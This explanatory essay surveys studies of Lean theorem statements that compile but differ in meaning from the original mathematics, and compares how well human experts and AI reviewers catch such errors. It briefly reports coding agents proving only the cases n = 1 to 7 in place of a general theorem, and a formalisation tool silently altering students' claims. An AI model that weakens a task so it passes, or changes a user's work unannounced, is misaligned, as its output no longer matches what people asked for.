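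## Experts reviewing theorem statements in Lean

Mathematicians who use Lean depend on review of theorem statements, much as developers who use Dafny depend on review of contracts. A Lean statement that differs in meaning from the original theorem is a misformalisation.

Lean can check a statement before it has a proof. An author can write `sorry` where the proof should go, and Lean provisionally accepts the statement if it compiles, meaning its symbols are defined and fit together. For example, Lean would reject a statement that multiplies two matrices of incompatible sizes, but it can't check whether the author meant to multiply matrices.

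### How a statement can compile and mean something else

Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, had AI systems translate 227 statements from university textbooks into Lean. One exercise concerns a nonempty set G of real n × n matrices that is closed under products and inverses, and asks for a proof that G contains the identity matrix. Without Lean's syntax, one translation comes to this:

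```
G is a nonempty set of real n × n matrices
if A ∈ G and B ∈ G, then A * B ∈ G
if A ∈ G, then A⁻¹ ∈ G
------------------------------------------
1 ∈ G
```

The 1 in the last line is the identity matrix. In the textbook, "closed under inverses" implies that every matrix in G has an inverse. Since G contains some matrix A, it also contains A⁻¹, and their product is the identity.

But a function in Lean has to return something for every input of the right type, even a matrix that has no inverse. For such a matrix, Lean's shared library, Mathlib, returns the zero matrix. Suppose that G contains only the zero matrix:

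| Line of the statement | Does it hold? |
|---|---|
| G is nonempty | Yes, it contains 0 |
| G is closed under products | Yes, because 0 * 0 = 0 |
| G is closed under inverses | Yes, because Mathlib sets 0⁻¹ to 0 |
| G contains the identity | No |

The Lean statement is false because it does not require every matrix in G to be invertible, although each line has an obvious counterpart in the textbook. Three reviewers rated the translation's faithfulness 10, 5 and 2 out of 10. Two language models rated it 6 and 10.

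An attempt to prove this statement would probably have exposed the error, but other errors make a theorem easier to prove. In *Formalizing Numerical Analysis*, Meek, Ge and colleagues (2026) had coding agents translate a textbook on differential equations into Lean. One theorem in the textbook covers matrices of every size n, but the agents instead proved seven separate theorems, for n = 1 to 7. Lean accepted all seven, although they do not cover larger matrices.

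The table lists examples from both projects.

| What changed | Example | Effect on the proof |
|---|---|---|
| A hypothesis is missing | The statement omits a ≤ b | Impossible, because the statement is false when b is smaller than a |
| A definition has an odd edge case | The zero matrix has an inverse | Impossible |
| A condition always holds | A condition on every loop in a region never uses the loop | Impossible, because the theorem needs the real condition |
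| The domain is smaller | n runs from 1 to 7 | Easier |
| There is an extra hypothesis | The statement assumes a bound on the size of a matrix | Easier |

### Mistakes that survived expert review

In *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026) checked how many mistakes remained in Lean statements after mathematicians had reviewed them closely. Their dataset, AnnalsChallenge, contains the main results of 50 papers from the *Annals*, one of the top journals in pure mathematics. The team wrote the statements by hand over ten months, starting with the easiest. Mathlib already had every definition needed for 36 of the 50.

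The team then reviewed each statement in depth, looking for wrong edge cases, missing hypotheses and differences from the paper. The reviewers had expertise in a range of fields and had used Lean before. After this review, they ran three AI audits of each statement, two with Claude Fable 5 and one with GPT 5.6 Sol Ultra. They prompted the models to look for subtle errors and suggested testing special cases or trying to disprove the statement. The mathematicians checked whatever the models reported.

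| What the audits found | Papers |
|---|---|
| Nothing of mathematical significance | 32 |
| A mistake in the Lean statement | 11 |
| A missing assumption in the published theorem | 7 |

After expert review, therefore, at least 22% of the statements still contained mistakes the team had introduced. The sample had only 50 statements, so the rate for similar work could plausibly be anywhere from about 13% to 35%.

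The paper doesn't describe the 11 mistakes, so it's hard to tell how difficult they were to spot. It also doesn't report how many mistakes the human reviewers had already caught. They would have found nearly four in five if they had caught 40 others, but fewer than one in three if they had caught five. The reviewers were checking their own team's work, and outsiders might have done better or worse.

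The missing assumptions allow a rough comparison between the human review and the audits. The paper lists nine published theorems with such slips. The human review caught two, and the audits apparently caught the other seven. Most were trivial. One theorem needs a certain set to be nonempty, and another is false for n = 2. A literal translation of such a theorem into Lean is false, but mathematicians fill in the missing assumptions as they read, so the omissions are easy to miss. The students who passed over three errors in a Z specification may have done the same.

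Browning and colleagues fixed every problem the audits found before releasing the statements. As of October 2026, they knew of no further misformalisations, and AI provers had produced accepted proofs of 40 of the 50 statements. Those proofs show that the 40 statements are true as written, but a statement weaker than intended could also be proved.

Browning and colleagues also give figures for Formal Conjectures, a public collection consisting mainly of open problems written in Lean. On 2 October 2026 it contained 3,604 statements, and its maintainers had merged 511 fixes for misformalisations. The ratio of fixes to statements, 14%, isn't an error rate, because fixes don't correspond one-to-one with faulty statements. The count also leaves out undiscovered errors. There may be many of these, because an open problem has no known proof that could expose a mistake by failing in Lean.

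### How often three reviewers agreed

Zhang and colleagues used three blinded reviewers, which makes it possible to measure agreement. They picked 60 of their textbook statements at random and had Aristotle, an AI system for formal mathematics, translate them. One translation was missing, so the reviewers scored the other 59 from 0 to 10. A score of 9 or 10 counted as "faithful", and a translation that didn't compile counted as unfaithful.

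The reviewers had graduate training in mathematics or computer science, which doesn't guarantee much experience with Lean. Two of them were also co-authors of the paper, and both said they had used language models a little during the review.

Pairs of reviewers gave the same verdict on 75.9% to 91.1% of the translations they both scored. Because most of the translations were faithful, reviewers who accepted translations at random, each at their own usual rate, would still have agreed 58% to 73% of the time.

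The same people also reviewed 67 translations by a different system. All of them compiled but had failed a check by two language models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Most of the translations were wrong.

| Reviewer | Accepted from the random sample | Accepted from the translations the models rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer 2 | 62% | 33% |
| Reviewer 3 | 86% | 27% |
| Reviewer 4 | 82% | 13% |

Reviewer 2 accepted the smallest share of the random sample but the largest share of the translations that the models had rejected, so differences in strictness can't explain all the disagreement. On 69 rejected translations with human verdicts, pairs of reviewers agreed about 70% to 75% of the time, but Cohen's kappa was only 0.12 to 0.27, which is not far above chance.

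Some disagreements were about what counts as a faithful translation, not about the mathematics. One exercise is to prove that the map taking x to (x, 1) is an injective homomorphism, meaning that it preserves multiplication and maps different elements to different elements. The translation states only that the map is injective, because Mathlib's version of the map is a homomorphism by definition. Whether this is faithful depends on whether a property that comes with a definition counts as stated. The reviewers gave the translation 7, 10 and 6, so the majority rejected it.

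### Errors that the majority accepted

Checks in Lean later showed that the majority had accepted at least three unfaithful translations. One of these, from the random sample, translated a textbook theorem that covers infinite series such as 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + …, which converges only because its positive and negative terms partly cancel. The translation used a Mathlib definition of sum that, for real numbers, also requires the series to converge when every term is made positive. The example series doesn't meet this requirement, so the Lean theorem doesn't cover it.

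Two reviewers gave this translation 10, and both language models accepted it. Reviewer 2 gave it 5, but the majority verdict was still "faithful".

The other two errors were among the 67 translations that the models had rejected. The first is the missing assumption a ≤ b from the earlier table. The second is a statement that a group has the same structure as the integers modulo 2p under multiplication. No group has this structure, because 0 has no multiplicative inverse. The integers modulo 2p form a group under addition, so a reader who recognises the symbol for them can easily overlook that the operation here is multiplication.

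Three is a minimum, because Zhang and colleagues did not check in Lean every translation that the majority accepted.

### How AI reviewers compared with a third person

Zhang and colleagues also had newer models review the rejected translations. Claude Opus 5.5 classified each one and could run Lean to check definitions, and GPT-6.1 Sol then reviewed the classification. Neither model saw the human scores. To compare the AI review with human review, the researchers took the translations on which two human reviewers agreed and measured how often the third reviewer and the AI review each matched that judgment.

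| Reviewers who agreed | Translations | Third reviewer matched them | AI review matched them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 4 | 47 | 77% | 89% |
| 2 and 4 | 45 | 80% | 91% |
| 2 and 3 | 43 | 84% | 84% |

The AI review did at least as well as the third person in each comparison. But a verdict that two people share can still be wrong, as it was for the series theorem. The AI review missed ten of the 57 errors identified by the majority verdict. In seven of those cases, Claude had flagged the error but was overruled in the final discussion.

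People can still correct models on matters of convention. Meek and colleagues used a language model to judge their agents' statements, and two authors who knew Lean re-graded 20 of them. They agreed with the model on 18. In the other two, the model had flagged a faithful statement because it misinterpreted a standard Mathlib convention.

A reviewer's objection also becomes less informative as the statements get better. Zhang and colleagues use a standard formula from medical testing:

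share of rejections that are real errors = e(1 − m) / (e(1 − m) + (1 − e)f)

If a reviewer accepts 10% of wrong statements and rejects 10% of faithful ones, the share of rejected statements that are wrong depends on how common errors are. It is 79% when 30% of all the statements reviewed are wrong, but only 8% when 1% are.

Something like this happened when GPT-5.2 judged translations by two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. GPT-5.2 rejected 54 translations that compiled, and the AI review found a real error in only four of them. Claude Opus 5.5 took part in that review, so it was partly judging its own work. But Lean also proved that nine of the rejected statements were equivalent to ones GPT-5.2 had accepted. The formula also applies to people, so if a human reviewed a very good model's statements, most of their rejections would be false alarms, and they might stop looking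 carefully.

### Errors in datasets that researchers had used for years

Researchers often test AI provers on two collections of Lean statements, miniF2F and ProofNet. The first has 488 problems, mostly from school competitions, and the second has undergraduate exercises. An error in either collection could mislead everyone who uses it.

In *ReForm*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) re-examined miniF2F and ProofNet to build ConsistencyCheck, a set of 859 items labelled "correct" or "incorrect". Two annotators independently compared each Lean statement with the original problem, and a senior annotator made the final decision. All the annotators were senior doctoral students who did research involving Lean. They found errors in 16.4% of the miniF2F statements and 38.5% of the ProofNet statements.

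In one ProofNet exercise, a is a root of x⁵ + √2x³ + √5x² + √7x + √11. The student has to show that a is also a root of some nonzero polynomial with rational coefficients and degree at most 80. The Lean version has 11 instead of √11 and "less than 80" instead of "at most 80".

The first error hides the second. Each of the four square roots can double the degree, so the degree is at most 5 × 2⁴ = 80. With 11 in place of √11, only three square roots remain, and the degree is at most 5 × 2³ = 40. The altered statement is therefore true, so proving it wouldn't reveal either mistake.

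Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025) report in *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* that the formal and informal statements differ for more than half of miniF2F's 488 problems, far more than the 16.4%. They corrected over 300 of the Lean statements. A stricter standard probably explains much of the gap. Ospanov and colleagues wanted the Lean version to be as hard as the competition problem, and they also found mistakes in the English versions. Chen and colleagues were strict in some ways too, since they counted a statement as incorrect if it supplied an answer that the problem left open. A dataset's error rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the reviewers counted as an error.

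Sixteen of the miniF2F statements were impossible to prove. Another 169 were easier than the original problem, 81 of them excessively so. There were probably fewer impossible statements because failed proofs drew attention to them, as with contracts, although the original authors may also have simplified more statements than they made impossible.

These simplifications inflated the scores of AI provers. On 45 test problems that miniF2F had oversimplified, Goedel-Prover-SFT proved 33 of the original Lean statements but only 13 of the corrected ones. A newer version proved 42 of the original statements and 36 of the corrected ones.

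Ospanov and colleagues also compared human and automated judgments of new translations. An automated judge accepted 97.5% of the translation model Herald's results on the test problems, while Lean experts accepted 62.7%. Part of the gap arose because the model had up to 128 attempts at each problem and the experts scored only the first one that compiled. When models had a single attempt, the automated judge was usually stricter than the experts. The judge used much older models than the AnnalsChallenge audits did, so its results are weak evidence of how well current models would judge translations.

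### What students noticed about their own proofs

In *LeanSide*, Guo, Kothari and colleagues (2026) tested whether people who don't know Lean can notice when their own writing has been formalised incorrectly. Twenty-three students on an advanced linear algebra course wrote proofs in ordinary language. The LeanSide system translated each step into Lean, tried to prove it and displayed the Lean claim in plain language. The program that produced the plain-language version received only the Lean code, so it couldn't copy the student's words. A researcher asked the students whether each plain-language version matched what they had meant.

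Experts judged 40 of roughly 1,155 steps unfaithful. The students agreed with the experts on 87% of the faithful steps and 83% of the unfaithful ones.

Unfaithful steps often arose because the system corrected a student's mistake. For instance, if a student forgot to transpose a matrix, the sizes no longer matched and the Lean version wouldn't compile, so the system sometimes added the transpose without being asked. Several students found their mistakes by noticing that the displayed claim differed from what they had written.

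In three cases, a student overlooked an unfaithful step and then made an unproductive revision. This usually happened when the system had proved the altered claim and marked it in green. Students looked first at the steps with error messages and paid less attention to the green ones. Guo and colleagues made students confirm every step before submitting their work, but most didn't check the steps until all the errors were gone.

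The 83% is encouraging, but the conditions were favourable. The students knew what they had meant, each step was short, and a researcher kept asking about it. Someone reviewing another person's theorem has none of these advantages. A plain-language version can also hide the kind of error in the matrix example, because "G is closed under inverses" is a natural translation of the Lean line and reads just like the textbook.

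Showing people the Lean code as well may not help beginners much. After a five-minute introduction to the syntax, 20 of the 23 students said they got no additional information they needed from reading the code. The other three found its comments useful. One learned that a step the system had verified was true only because both sides were 0, not for the reason the student had in mind.

### A test with planted errors

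Audits count only the errors that somebody eventually found, so they can't show what share of errors an expert reviewer catches. Nobody seems to have run a controlled experiment that plants known errors in some theorem statements and asks experts which statements are faithful. Without the catch rate and false alarm rate from such an experiment, the earlier calculation of how many errors survive a second reviewer has no reliable inputs.

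Much of the material for such an experiment already exists. The corrected miniF2F provides hundreds of Lean statements paired with their corrected versions. An experimenter could give each expert one statement from each pair, chosen at random, along with the original problem. The pairs should include both statements that are impossible to prove and statements that are too easy, since reviewers may be better at spotting one kind than the other. miniF2F is widely used, so some experts would recognise the problems. The 11 faulty AnnalsChallenge statements would be a harder test because each had already passed careful human review, but 11 are too few for a precise estimate.
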